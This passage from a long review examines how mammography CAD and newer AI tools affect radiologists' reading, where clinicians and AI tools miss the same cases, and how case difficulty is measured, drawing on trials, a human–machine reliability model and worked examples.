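This calculation is crude because it pools cases of very different difficulty. The gap on the correctly marked cancers could also be chance, and reassurance from blank printouts may explain some of the fall on normal cases. All 20 readers in Study 1 and 11 of those in Study 2 had read the trial's cases unaided, and comparing those readings would show whether the Study 1 readers were more reluctant from the start.

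The harm was much smaller in the trial, which compared each reader with herself. On the cancers the tool missed, the net loss was about two percentage points.

Two other features of the experiments limit how far their results apply to a real clinic. Cancers made up half of the cases, and readers may behave differently when cancer is rare, although this cannot explain the difference between the groups, who saw the same films. The readers in Study 1 also expected a more sensitive tool. In each of the trial's sets, between one in 12 and one in four of the unmarked cases was a cancer, compared with one in three in the new set. A blank printout was therefore a less reliable sign that the woman was healthy than the readers had reason to think. It would be much more reliable in a clinic, where cancer is far rarer. Alberdi and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a missing prompt can be rational,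 particularly when most of the prompts that appear are false.

### Overlooked or dismissed

A blank printout could lead a reader to miss a cancer in two ways. She might never see the cancer because she searches less thoroughly, expecting the tool to have marked anything important. Or she might see a doubtful sign and decide it is harmless because the tool has not marked it.

The clearest data on this come from the paper forms that Alberdi and colleagues analysed in 2008. Readers scored each feature they marked from 1 to 5 for suspicion, and a score of 3 or higher was likely to lead to a recall. For the 45 cancers that at least one reader failed to recall, the expert identified 82 cancerous features, and the tool correctly prompted 48 of them.

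| Change when the same readers had prompts | Marked at all | Marked as suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| 48 features with a correct prompt | +1.6 points | +2.0 points |
| 34 features without a correct prompt | −4.7 points | −3.7 points |

All four changes were statistically significant. If readers had still noticed the unprompted features but judged them harmless, more of these features should have received a low score on the forms. Instead, the share with a low score fell by about one point, from 4.7 to 3.7. This fits better with readers searching less thoroughly.

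It is not decisive, however. The instructions asked readers to mark features that suggested cancer or needed further investigation, so a reader who looked at a feature and dismissed it had little reason to record it. The forms therefore don't show whether readers overlooked or rejected the features they left unmarked.

Other evidence points towards dismissal. Readers in the trial could say that they were unsure about a case and wanted to discuss it. The 2004 paper reports that when readers had been unsure about a normal case without prompts, they tended to move closer to "no recall" with them. Unsure readers had presumably already seen something, though regression to the mean could produce the same shift. The observational study, in which some readers took a missing prompt as a reason not to recall, also fits dismissal. In 2005 Alberdi and colleagues wrote that less attentive reading was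 plausible but that they had found no evidence of it in the trial or the follow-up studies. They had not recorded where readers looked, so they had little chance of finding any.

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Jessie Gommers and colleagues used eye tracking to record where radiologists looked as they read mammograms with and without a modern AI tool. There were 12 radiologists from ten institutions, according to HealthDay's *AI support improves breast cancer detection accuracy in mammography* (2025). With the AI, they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and their accuracy improved. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, but a cancer that the AI misses lies in the part of the breast that now gets less attention.

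Readers do not always search less with computer marks, though. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes drawn around possible nodules, and again at least two weeks later without the boxes. With the boxes, the radiologists took 4.9 seconds longer per image and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lung. These figures come only from the 96 X-rays where the box was in the right place. Every radiologist also saw the boxes in the first session, so some of the extra time may have been due to unfamiliarity with the images.

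The 12 X-rays that had a nodule but no boxes are closer to Study 1. One radiologist identified eight of these correctly without the computer's aid and only two with it. The other two radiologists did slightly better with the aid. Twelve images are far too few to generalize about radiologists, but averaging the three results would have hidden how much worse one radiologist did with the aid.

### Showing the prompts later, or warning that they err

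A reader who searches less because she relies on the prompts could search first and see the prompts afterwards. The instructions in the UK trial asked for this, and American regulators require it for mammography, but it is uncertain whether it works. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people covered less of the image on their first look when they knew CAD would follow than when they had no CAD.

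Kunar tested the order of events in two experiments with 20 people each, recruited through the University of Warwick. Their average age was about 19, and they had no training in reading mammograms. She taught them to recognise a few cancers, which she had pasted onto normal mammograms, and then showed them 1,000 images, 100 of which contained a cancer. A red box marked 60 of the cancers correctly and was in the wrong place for another 20. The last 20 had no box.

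In one experiment, participants either saw the boxes from the start or searched unaided and answered, then saw any box and answered again. They missed 29% of cancers with the boxes there from the start and 21% when they searched first, with no significant difference in false alarms. Nearly all of the improvement came from images with a box in the wrong place. The order made no significant difference on cancers with no box. On correctly marked cancers, searching first raised the miss rate from 6% to 11%, perhaps because people stuck to their first answer. The overall benefit of searching first would therefore shrink with a more accurate tool.

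Even the improvement on wrongly placed boxes may not mean people found more cancers. Participants only said whether a cancer was present, not where. Someone who had missed the cancer on the first look could have seen a box around healthy tissue, changed her answer to "present" and scored a hit. Kunar thinks people tended to trust the box in this way, and says future studies should ask for the location. The second look lasted only about half a second on average, which makes a fresh search seem unlikely.

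Letting participants choose whether to see the boxes was less successful. In the other experiment, participants who could ask for the boxes after their first answer did so on only 34% of images. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared automatically, but raised fewer false alarms.

Another option is to warn people that the aid makes mistakes. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, ran three experiments with 40 untrained participants each. Half of each group read a message about the benefits of the boxes and half read a warning. A mild warning, that the boxes could cause people to miss a cancer if used incorrectly, had no measurable effect. A much stronger one told people that the boxes were often incorrect and to ignore them. When half of the images contained a cancer, people who read the strong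 warning missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms on images with a misplaced box, and did no worse on correctly marked cancers. When only one image in ten contained a cancer, the strong warning reduced false alarms but not misses.

The strong warning did not help with unmarked cancers either. The comparison also favors the warning, because the other half of the participants had read an instruction to use the boxes, and some of the difference may be due to that instruction. A clinic would also have little reason to buy a tool and tell its staff to ignore it.

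These participants were students who looked at each image for a second or two, so trained readers might respond differently to either remedy. In 2005, Alberdi and colleagues suggested a remedy closer to the problem in Study 1. Fictitious cases with incorrect CAD output would occasionally be mixed into readers' normal workload to remind them of the kinds of mistakes the tool makes. They also doubted that anyone could completely ignore a missing prompt, or should, because it carries some information. They thought it might be better to give readers a procedure for weighing it properly.

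## When the aid and the clinician fail on the same cases

In the follow-up experiments, the cancers that the tool had missed were also hard for unaided readers to find. A tool like that gives most of its correct advice on cancers that readers would have found anyway.

A tool can correct a clinician's mistake only if it gets that case right. Suppose a clinician misses 20 of 100 cancers and a tool also misses 20. If the two sets of misses are unrelated, the tool should miss about a fifth of the clinician's 20, leaving 16 where a correct mark could help. If the tool misses exactly the same 20, all 80 of its correct marks are on cancers the clinician finds without it. Its sensitivity is 80% either way. A clinician and a tool are said to have shared errors when they get the same cases wrong more often than expected by chance.

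### Shared misses in the UK trial

Povyakalo and colleagues report the tool's sensitivity separately for the easier cancers and for the difficult ones, which at least half of the unaided readers had missed. The top two rows of this table give their figures for the 44 less able readers and for the tool alone. The last row and the last column are calculated from those figures.

| | 45 easier cancers | 15 difficult cancers | All 60 |
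|---|---|---|---|
| Found by readers without prompts | 89.8% | 29.3% | 74.7% |
| Marked by the tool | 37 (82.2%) | 4 (26.7%) | 41 (68.3%) |
| Missed by both | 1.8% | 51.9% | 14.3% |

On the easier cancers, readers missed 10.2% and the tool missed 17.8%. If those misses were independent within the group, both would miss 0.102 × 0.178, or 1.8%. On the difficult cancers, the same calculation gives 0.707 × 0.733, or 51.8%. The easier cancers make up three-quarters of the set, so both would miss 0.75 × 1.8% + 0.25 × 51.8%, or about 14%, of all the cancers.

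Readers and the tool missed the same cancers much more often than expected from their overall sensitivities. Readers missed 25.3% of all cancers and the tool missed 31.7%, so if their misses were independent, both would miss about 8%. For every 100 cancers, a reader misses about 25, and the tool marks about 11 of these instead of the 17 expected from its sensitivity. The tool would help a reader find at most 11 more cancers, since readers in the trial often did not recall patients whose cancers it had correctly marked.

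The 14% figure assumes that misses are unrelated within each group, but the raw counts from 2005 give nearly the same answer without that assumption. The tool also failed to mark the cancer correctly in 427 of the 741 unaided misses, and those 427 are 14.3% of all unaided decisions on cancers. (These counts treat 45 cancers as correctly marked, not 41, which lowers the expected share to 6.2%.) The larger uncertainty comes from having only 15 difficult cancers. The 95% confidence interval for the tool's sensitivity on them is 8% to 55%, which is still entirely below the 68% to 92% interval for the easier cancers.

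A tool with the same overall sensitivity could have been far more useful. If it had marked all 15 difficult cancers and only 26 of the easier ones, it would still have marked 41 of the 60, but the share missed by both the clinician and the tool would have been about 3%.

### A model of the reader and the machine together

The City University group set out the theory behind this before publishing their analyses of the trial. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, treat the reader and the machine as two parts of one system whose output is the decision whether to recall. They consider only women with cancer, so a machine failure is a cancer that the machine does not prompt correctly, and a reader failure is a cancer that the reader does not recall.

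Their first model follows the official procedure. The reader and the tool search the films separately, and the reader then judges everything that either of them noticed. A cancer escapes the search only if both overlook it:

P(both overlook it) = P(machine overlooks it) × P(reader overlooks it) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two probabilities rise and fall together from case to case. It is zero if difficulty for the aid is unrelated to difficulty for the clinician, positive if the same cancers are hard for both, and negative if each does well on the cancers the other finds hard. In the trial's figures above, the covariance is the difference between 14% and 8%, or six percentage points.

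Strigini and colleagues reject this model as a description of real reading. It assumes that the tool does not affect how the reader searches or judges, and they could not be sure of that. They also could not tell where a reader's search ends and her judgement begins, which makes the separate probabilities very hard to estimate.

Their second model drops both assumptions. It looks only at the reader's final decision, and asks how often she fails when the machine has succeeded and how often when it has failed. For a class x of similar cancers, let

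- m(x) be the probability that the machine fails,
- a(x) be the probability that the reader fails when the machine has succeeded,
- b(x) be the probability that the reader fails when the machine has failed.

The machine succeeds with probability 1 − m(x), so the reader's overall chance of failure on class x is

a(x) × (1 − m(x)) + b(x) × m(x) = a(x) + m(x) × t(x), where t(x) = b(x) − a(x)

The index t(x) is how much more often the reader fails when the machine has failed than when it has succeeded. An index of 1 means that she is right exactly when the machine is right, and 0 means that her results don't depend on whether the machine was right. Even at 0, the machine could affect how well she does, since a reader who distrusts the prompts and ignores them could still find them distracting.

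### Why a tenfold improvement can achieve almost nothing

To show how the formula works, Strigini and colleagues invented realistically sized figures for two classes of cancer. They assumed that difficult cancers make up a larger share of the cancers in a trial than in real screening, as they often do.

| | Easy | Difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in the trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share of cancers in the field | 90% | 10% |
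| Machine fails, m | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Reader fails when machine succeeds, a | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Reader fails when machine fails, b | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Index, t | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Reader fails overall, a + m × t | 0.143 | 0.605 |

Weighting the last row by the shares gives a failure rate of 0.235 in the trial and 0.189 in the field. The reader and the machine are the same in both, and only the mix of cancers differs.

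Suppose the machine's designers can cut its failures tenfold on either the easy or the difficult cancers. Choosing the difficult ones lowers the field failure rate more, even though easy cancers are nine times as common. Cutting m from 0.41 to 0.041 on difficult cancers lowers the rate from 0.189 to 0.171, while cutting it from 0.07 to 0.007 on easy cancers lowers the rate only to 0.187.

Per 10,000 cancers in the field, the improvement on easy cancers gives about 570 more correct prompts and prevents 23 misses, while the improvement on difficult cancers gives about 370 more and prevents 185. The reduction in the overall miss rate is the class's share of cancers, times the cut in m, times t, and t is more than twelve times as large for difficult cancers. Choosing between the improvements by testing the machine alone would lead to the wrong choice, because the improvement on easy cancers raises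 the machine's sensitivity more.

Averaging over the classes, the formula becomes

P(reader fails) = average of a + (average of m) × (average of t) + covariance of m and t

With the field figures, this is 0.166 + 0.009 + 0.014 = 0.189. The covariance is positive because the machine fails most on the cancers where its failures are linked most strongly to the reader's. It adds 0.014 to the failure rate, more than the 0.009 from the product of the averages. Even if the machine never missed a cancer, the failure rate would still be 0.166, the first term, unless the readers improved.

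All of this assumes that readers react to the new machine as they did to the old one. Strigini and colleagues expect this to be true only for small changes, since readers who notice that the machine has improved may become less attentive. They add that designers can often reduce missed cancers by accepting more false prompts, but too many would make the tool useless.

### What the index cannot separate

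The reader may fail more often on cancers the machine misses simply because those cancers are harder to detect, so a large t does not necessarily measure how much the machine's advice sways the reader. Strigini and colleagues give this warning themselves and prefer to call t a "coherence index".

Their own difficult class could contain such a mixture undetected. Suppose it consists of two equal halves, and the reader ignores the machine in both.

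| | Machine misses | Reader misses, whatever the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Faint cancers (half) | 10% | 21% |
| Almost invisible cancers (half) | 72% | 100% |

Out of 100 such cancers, the machine misses 41, and the reader misses about 90% of those. The machine marks the other 59, and the reader misses about 40% of them. These figures match those for the difficult class in the example, including the t of 0.50, even though the machine here has no influence on the reader. The tenfold improvement on difficult cancers would then save nobody, and the field failure rate would stay at 0.189.

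The UK trial shows how much of the index can come from difficulty alone. In the sessions without prompts, readers missed 57% of the cancers that the tool had failed to mark and 14% of those it had marked, which gives an index of 0.43. In the sessions with prompts, the index was about 0.47. Dividing the 60 cancers into finer classes would shrink both numbers, because treating them as one class makes the shared difficulty look as large as possible. Still, an analyst with only the prompted sessions might have attributed the whole 0.47 to the tool, when prompts appear to have added about 0.04.

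One way to tell whether clinicians err because of wrong advice or because the cases are hard is to have them read the same cases unaided. An experimenter could also choose at random which cases get wrong advice, so that the advice is unrelated to difficulty and any difference in errors is due to the advice. That design measures how readily clinicians follow wrong advice, but it does not show whether a real product would make its errors on the cases that clinicians find hard.

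### Modern mammography AI and the cancers radiologists miss

The tool in the trial is more than twenty years old. Newer systems learn which features go with cancer by training on large collections of images. That might have made their mistakes less like a reader's.

Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, tested two publicly available neural networks, GMIC and GLAM, on 729 cancers from the Australian screening programme. Every woman had an earlier mammogram that two radiologists reported as normal. Experienced radiologists compared the earlier and later images and classed about a quarter of the cancers as "missed", meaning the cancer was visible on the earlier mammogram but nobody had acted on it.

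GMIC detected 83.0% of these missed cancers and 89.5% of the others, while GLAM detected 79.8% and 87.3%. Both networks also did worse where radiologists disagreed about a cancer's location. GMIC's sensitivity was 95.5% where two radiologists had drawn almost identical boxes around the cancer and 90.8% where their boxes matched least.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that adding AI to the two radiologists could identify over 82% of the cancers that would otherwise be overlooked. This is probably far too optimistic. They do not make clear which mammograms the networks read, but GMIC detected nearly 89% of the cancers that the experts could not see on the earlier image even in hindsight. That would be astonishing if the networks had read the earlier images, so they more likely read the later ones, on which the screening programme had also found the cancers. In that case, their figure is how often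 the AI finds a cancer one screening round after radiologists missed it. The missed cancers would also have grown by then and become easier to detect, so a gap of about seven points may understate how much the same images are difficult for both the networks and the radiologists.

A Korean study by Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, reports how many cancers were found by both a commercial AI and radiologists, by only the AI, by only the radiologists, and by neither. It included 454 women who had developed cancer in the second breast after treatment for the first. The researchers ran the AI on the mammogram from around the time of diagnosis and compared its result with the radiologists' original report. They counted the AI as finding a cancer only if it marked the right place.

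| | AI found it | AI missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists found it | 205 | 38 |
| Radiologists missed it | 66 | 145 |

This is good evidence that AI can find cancers that radiologists miss, and the AI also had a higher sensitivity, 59.7% against 53.5%. But the AI and the radiologists often missed the same cancers. The AI missed 183 and the radiologists missed 211. If their misses were unrelated, they would have had about 85 in common, but they had 145. The AI found 66 of the cancers the radiologists missed, while an AI with the same sensitivity and unrelated errors would have found about 126.

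Some of the 145 cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram. Doctors found the radiologists' misses with other methods, such as ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), and four in five of the women in the study had dense breast tissue, which can hide a cancer. But invisible cancers could explain the whole overlap only if they made up about 133 of the 145. If there were fewer, the rest of the overlap would come from cancers that were visible but hard for both the radiologists and the aid to detect.

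Radiologists would also not necessarily have caught all 66 extra cancers with the AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 0 to 100, and Jung and colleagues counted any score above 10 as positive. The median score was 80.9 for cancers that both the radiologists and the AI found, but only 33.4 for those that the AI alone found. A radiologist who has learned that low scores are usually false alarms would have less reason to act on the AI's marks for the cancers she would miss on her own.

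### Interval cancers as a test

Interval cancers are a natural test of whether AI finds what readers miss, because each was diagnosed after a normal screening result. The share that AI finds varies a good deal with the sample and how strictly researchers check that it marked the right location.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) evaluates Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services. The AI's sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first reader. Both figures are low because the researchers followed the women for 39 months, so the total includes cancers that appeared long after the mammogram. The AI detected a quarter of the interval cancers, but its specificity was slightly lower than the first reader's, at 94.3% against 95.2%.

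*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (2025) ranked examinations from Norway by AI score. The top tenth included 93% of the cancers caught at screening and 38% of the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Random scores would have put 10% of each there, so the AI picked up something in many women whom readers had cleared, but it did far better on the cancers that readers had already found.

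A high score does not prove that the AI detected the cancer, and the Norwegian researchers did not check where its marks were. Two smaller studies suggest that the location matters. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), the AI marked the right place in 16 of 46 interval cancers and a wrong place in 11. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026) covered women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy markers. The AI gave an intermediate or high score to ten of 18 interval cancers but located only three of them.

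AI cannot find a cancer on a screening image if the cancer had not yet developed or does not show. Radiologists judged that 19 of the 46 cancers in the tomosynthesis study had not been visible at screening. In a Swiss programme, radiologists who looked back at the screening mammograms for 119 interval cancers found no abnormality in 82 cases (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*). An AI that finds a sixth to a third of all interval cancers may therefore be finding a larger share of those that could have been found at screening.

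AI and human readers also seem to miss different kinds of cases. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) studied 26 cancers on which the two had disagreed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, against 21 mm for those the human readers missed. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) found a difference in the same direction, with averages of about 10 mm and 16 mm. Both samples are very small. The second study had eight cancers missed by the AI and 15 missed by at least one of five radiologists. The first included only disagreements, so it cannot show how often both fail together.

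When the AI is right and the reader is wrong, the AI helps only if someone accepts its finding. In Sossavi and colleagues' experiment, second radiologists reviewed the marks of a first reader, which was sometimes the AI, and dismissed 13 correct AI marks. In a British study of 50,000 women, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), human readers settled disagreements between the AI and the first reader. They corrected many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women whose cancer appeared later, either between screening rounds or at the next one. One would expect readers to dismiss some correct marks if the marks that matter most point to cancers that people find hard to recognise.

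### Skin images that defeat both networks and dermatologists

In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five neural networks to sort magnified photographs of skin lesions into eight diagnoses, including melanoma and ordinary moles. Each network classified only images it had not seen in training. All five misclassified the same 823 images.

To see whether this could be chance, Cino and colleagues randomly shuffled each network's errors among the images 100,000 times, without changing how many errors it made. The shuffles typically produced between zero and three images that every network got wrong. That rules out coincidence, but the networks had similar designs and the same training images, so they could have learned to make the same mistakes.

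Cino and colleagues asked six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, to diagnose 190 images that the networks had misclassified and 80 that every network had classified correctly.

| | Networks all wrong | Networks all right |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' accuracy | 29.6% | 66.2% |
| Agreement with the true diagnosis (kappa) | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Agreement among the dermatologists (kappa) | 0.275 | 0.456 |
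| Melanomas correctly identified | 53% | 90% |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the images the networks misclassified, experienced dermatologists did barely better than guessing. They had not seen the networks' answers, so the networks cannot have misled them. Cino and colleagues note that an earlier study found physicians less accurate on images that an AI had misclassified. Readers could take this as harm done by the AI, but the result would be the same if those images were hard for both. The index t has the same problem.

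The contrast is probably larger than it would be in practice, because it is between images that no network could classify and images that all of them could, with everything in between left out. The mix of diseases also differed between the two sets. Ten of the control images showed vascular lesions, all of which the dermatologists identified, but only a few of the hard images did. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only six dermatologists.

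The cause of these errors is less clear than the abstract suggests. The abstract names image quality as a primary driver, but the dermatologists flagged only 18 of the 270 images as blurred or otherwise too poor to diagnose. Even if all 18 were in the hard group, they would make up less than a tenth of it. In their conclusion, Cino and colleagues say that image quality only partly explains the errors and that the cause remains an open question.

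### A proposal to measure the overlap before buying the tool

Hospitals now use large language models as a second check on diagnoses, but a model's average accuracy doesn't show whether it will catch the errors their own doctors make. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that each hospital test this on its own cases before adopting a model. They draw on a software engineering study by Knight and Leveson (1986), who ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their errors had been unrelated.

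In the proposed audit, clinicians record a diagnosis and plan before they see the model's. The hospital runs a fixed version of the model on the same information, and evaluators score both against a predefined standard. Every case falls into one of four cells: both right, only the model wrong, only the clinician wrong, or both wrong. Comparing the unaided clinician with the model alone identifies errors the model could correct. To measure how clinicians would respond to the model, the audit has a second stage in which they use it.

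Amoei and colleagues give a hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases in which only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075, or 0.71%, of cases. The overlap in the audit is 2.1 times that. As an example limit, Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital should not go ahead if the overlap is more than 1.2 times the rate expected from unrelated errors.

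That ratio is a poor test by itself. In the invented audit, the model is right in 8.0 of every 9.5 cases that clinicians get wrong, or 84%. With unrelated errors it would be right in 92.5% of them. The model fails by the ratio, yet it could correct nearly as many mistakes as an ideal one. The Korean mammography figures give a ratio of 1.7, which would also fail, although the AI found 66 cancers that radiologists had missed. Cases that nobody could get right push the ratio up without making the tool any less useful on the rest. A more useful test for a hospital would compare the share of clinicians' errors that the model gets right with the new errors it might introduce, and the audit collects both figures.

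The test Amoei and colleagues propose also needs a large sample, as they acknowledge. Even if the aid's and the clinician's errors were unrelated, the pair would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts check 20,000 diagnoses, let alone repeat the check after each major update to the model, as the proposal requires.

The "both wrong" cell also combines two different situations. If the doctor and the model reach the same wrong diagnosis, the agreement will reassure the doctor. If they reach different wrong diagnoses, the disagreement at least signals a problem, and Amoei and colleagues would send such cases to an independent second clinician. An audit could distinguish the two situations by recording whether the wrong answers matched.

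The proposal is conceptual, and Amoei and colleagues know of no published audit of this kind for language models and a hospital's own clinicians. They do cite Zöller and colleagues (2025), who compared physicians and language models on 2,133 written test cases and found that a physician's errors differed more from a model's than one model's errors did from another's. But the difference can disappear if the model is given the physician's answer first. In a sample of 58 cases from a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026), the model included every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered second, and 3% when it answered first.

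## How case difficulty is defined and measured

The claim that an aid helps on easy cases and harms on hard ones requires a definition of a hard case. Most of the studies so far measured difficulty by counting the errors clinicians made without the aid. Others rely on expert opinion, disagreement between readers, reading time, image features, disease rarity or the AI's own score. These measures classify different cases as hard, so the choice of measure can change the conclusion about whether an aid helps or harms.

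### Counting errors and asking experts

The most direct measure of difficulty is the share of unaided readers who get a case wrong, called d in the UK re-analysis. Tao, Gandomkar and colleagues (2023) applied it to 60 mammograms of dense breasts in *Using Radiomics-Based Machine Learning to Create Targeted Test Sets*. Twenty radiologists from an Asian country and 16 from a Pacific country read the mammograms independently. For the 40 women without cancer, difficulty was the share of radiologists who raised a false alarm. Each of the 20 cancers had two scores: the share of radiologists who rated the case as normal, and the share who failed to mark the right place. The second is stricter because it also counts radiologists who suspected cancer but marked the wrong place.

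This measure captures mistakes that readers didn't notice making, which most of the others cannot do. But it requires many readings. Tao and colleagues needed 2,160 for 60 cases, and with 16 radiologists a single answer still changes a case's difficulty by six points. The score also depends on who reads the case. Tao and colleagues scored the two groups separately, and they cite research in which Vietnamese radiologists tended to overlook star-shaped cancers while Australian radiologists had trouble with vague densities. Scores from one country may therefore sort cases wrongly for another.

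A single missed diagnosis does not show that a case is hard, since the doctor may have been tired or looking for something else. *Incidental Malignancies in the Emergency Department* describes one way to check. The researchers mixed nine cancer cases that an emergency department had missed with nine cases without cancer, and showed all 18 to emergency physicians. If most physicians find a cancer in such a test, the original miss was probably an oversight.

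Expert ratings need only a handful of people, who can also explain why a case is hard. The senior readers in the follow-up experiments predicted quite well how many colleagues would recall each cancer. But experts who already know where a cancer is may underestimate how easily others overlook it. Raters may also be among the readers being studied. In *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances*, five radiologists rated the difficulty of whole test sets from 1 to 9, and the analysis included their own readings. The researchers acknowledge that this could cause bias, though the five supplied less than 0.56% of the data. A rating for a whole set does not show which of its cases are hard.

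### Disagreement and reading time

Where two people already read every mammogram, researchers can use their disagreements to measure case difficulty without extra readings. Skaane, Østerås and colleagues (2023), in *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis*, analysed a screening trial in Oslo that compared ordinary mammography with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture of the breast. Pairs of radiologists found 227 cancers with tomosynthesis, and one of the two had missed the cancer in 71 of these cases (31%).

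Disagreement between readers is a good sign that a case is borderline but a poor sign that it is very hard. If a share p of readers miss a cancer, two readers picked at random disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% when half of readers miss the cancer, and 18% when either 10% or 90% miss it. In Oslo, both readers of the ordinary mammograms missed 55 cancers that tomosynthesis revealed. Because the two readers agreed, a measure based on their disagreement would count all 55 as easy.

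Disagreement also depends on the scale that readers use. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, six radiologists graded prostate scans for suspicion of cancer on a standard five-point scale. Without AI, their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.735 for grade 5 but 0.186 for the middle grade, 3. Some of that gap probably reflects real uncertainty about the patient, but some may arise because grade 3 has a neighbouring grade on either side and grade 5 has only one.

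Reading time is also easy to collect, because the viewing software can log it. It captures hesitation. In one part of the Oslo trial, radiologists took a median of 151 seconds over the cancers they found and 62 seconds over normal examinations. But a reader can only hesitate over something she has noticed. Skaane and colleagues looked at 28 star-shaped cancers that were visible only on tomosynthesis and had been missed by one of the two readers. In 13 of the 28, the reader who missed the cancer had spent less time on the examination than the median for a normal one.

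Doctors who work from written cases may not spend more time on the ones they get wrong. In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, physicians spent a median of 5.9 minutes on the cases they solved and 4.8 minutes on those they got wrong, but the difference was not significant. Their median confidence was 8 out of 10 for both.

Reading times recorded with an aid are even less useful as a measure of difficulty, because the aid changes them. *Interpretation time for screening mammography* estimates that each CAD mark lengthens a reading by about 4.35%. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, German radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified. The mammograms tagged as normal may have been easier, but the tag may also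 have led the radiologists to read them faster.

### Image features, rarity and the AI's own score

Researchers can sort cases by features such as breast density or lesion size before anyone has read them, and use the same categories in every study. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence support system for breast cancer screening*, for example, found that AI significantly improved radiologists' performance in moderately dense breasts. But density is only a rough measure of difficulty. Among the star-shaped cancers that only tomosynthesis revealed in Oslo, average density on a four-point scale was 2.57 when one reader missed the cancer and 2.62 when both found it.

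Tao and colleagues extracted 203 features from each region of the mammogram and trained models on them to tell the most difficult third of cases from the easiest third. They measured success by the chance that a model ranks a difficult case above an easy one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This chance was 0.90 in one group of radiologists and 0.75 in the other for false alarms, 0.66 and 0.73 for missed cancers, and 0.45 and 0.60 for errors about the cancer's location. The models would probably do worse on an ordinary mix of cases, because the researchers had removed the middle third. That left only 15 or 16 cancers for the models of missed cancers.

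Difficulty is also hard to predict from text. In a 2024 competition to do this for medical exam questions, the best system achieved a correlation of only 0.25, according to *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026).

Rarity is a proxy for inexperience, since clinicians will have seen few cases of a rare disease and an AI's training data will contain few. Measuring it takes only a disease register, but it can mislead when something else makes the disease hard to recognise. The Oslo figures give a mild example. Thirty of the 230 cancers were invasive lobular cancers, a less common type. Readers of ordinary mammograms found 19 of these 30 (63%) and 156 of the other 200 (78%). With tomosynthesis, they found 28 of the 30 and 199 of the 200. Lobular cancers were equally uncommon with both methods, so most of the gap on ordinary mammograms must come from how these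 cancers appear on them.

An AI's uncertainty is available for every new patient before anyone knows the diagnosis. The mammography system in *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography* scores each suspicious area from 1 to 10, and its predictions are more certain near either end of the scale than in the middle. The cases with uncertain predictions are not necessarily the ones that clinicians find difficult, and an AI's confident predictions can also be wrong.

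### The same ten cancers under seven measures

The first section used ten invented cancers, six of which the tool had marked. The next table adds invented values for the other measures. Experts rate difficulty from 1 to 10, density runs from 1 to 4, and the tool's score runs from 1 (healthy) to 10 (cancer).

| Cancer | Readers who miss it | Chance that two readers disagree | Expert rating | Reading time (seconds) | Density | Uncommon type? | Tool's score |
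|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1 | 40 | 2 | no | 10 |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 1 | 45 | 4 | no | 10 |
| 3 | 10% | 18% | 2 | 60 | 2 | yes | 9 |
| 4 | 10% | 18% | 2 | 55 | 3 | yes | 8 |
| 5 | 20% | 32% | 2 | 110 | 1 | no | 6 |
| 6 | 30% | 42% | 4 | 120 | 4 | no | 9 |
| 7 | 50% | 50% | 7 | 130 | 3 | no | 5 |
| 8 | 60% | 48% | 3 | 90 | 2 | no | 4 |
| 9 | 80% | 32% | 8 | 35 | 4 | yes | 2 |
| 10 | 90% | 18% | 9 | 30 | 3 | no | 1 |

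In the original example, the aid led the reader to recall cancers 5 and 6, which she had missed without it, and to miss cancers 7 and 8, which she had recalled. The aid's effect on "the three hardest cancers" depends on how difficulty is measured.

| Measure | Three hardest | Recalled without the aid | Recalled with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
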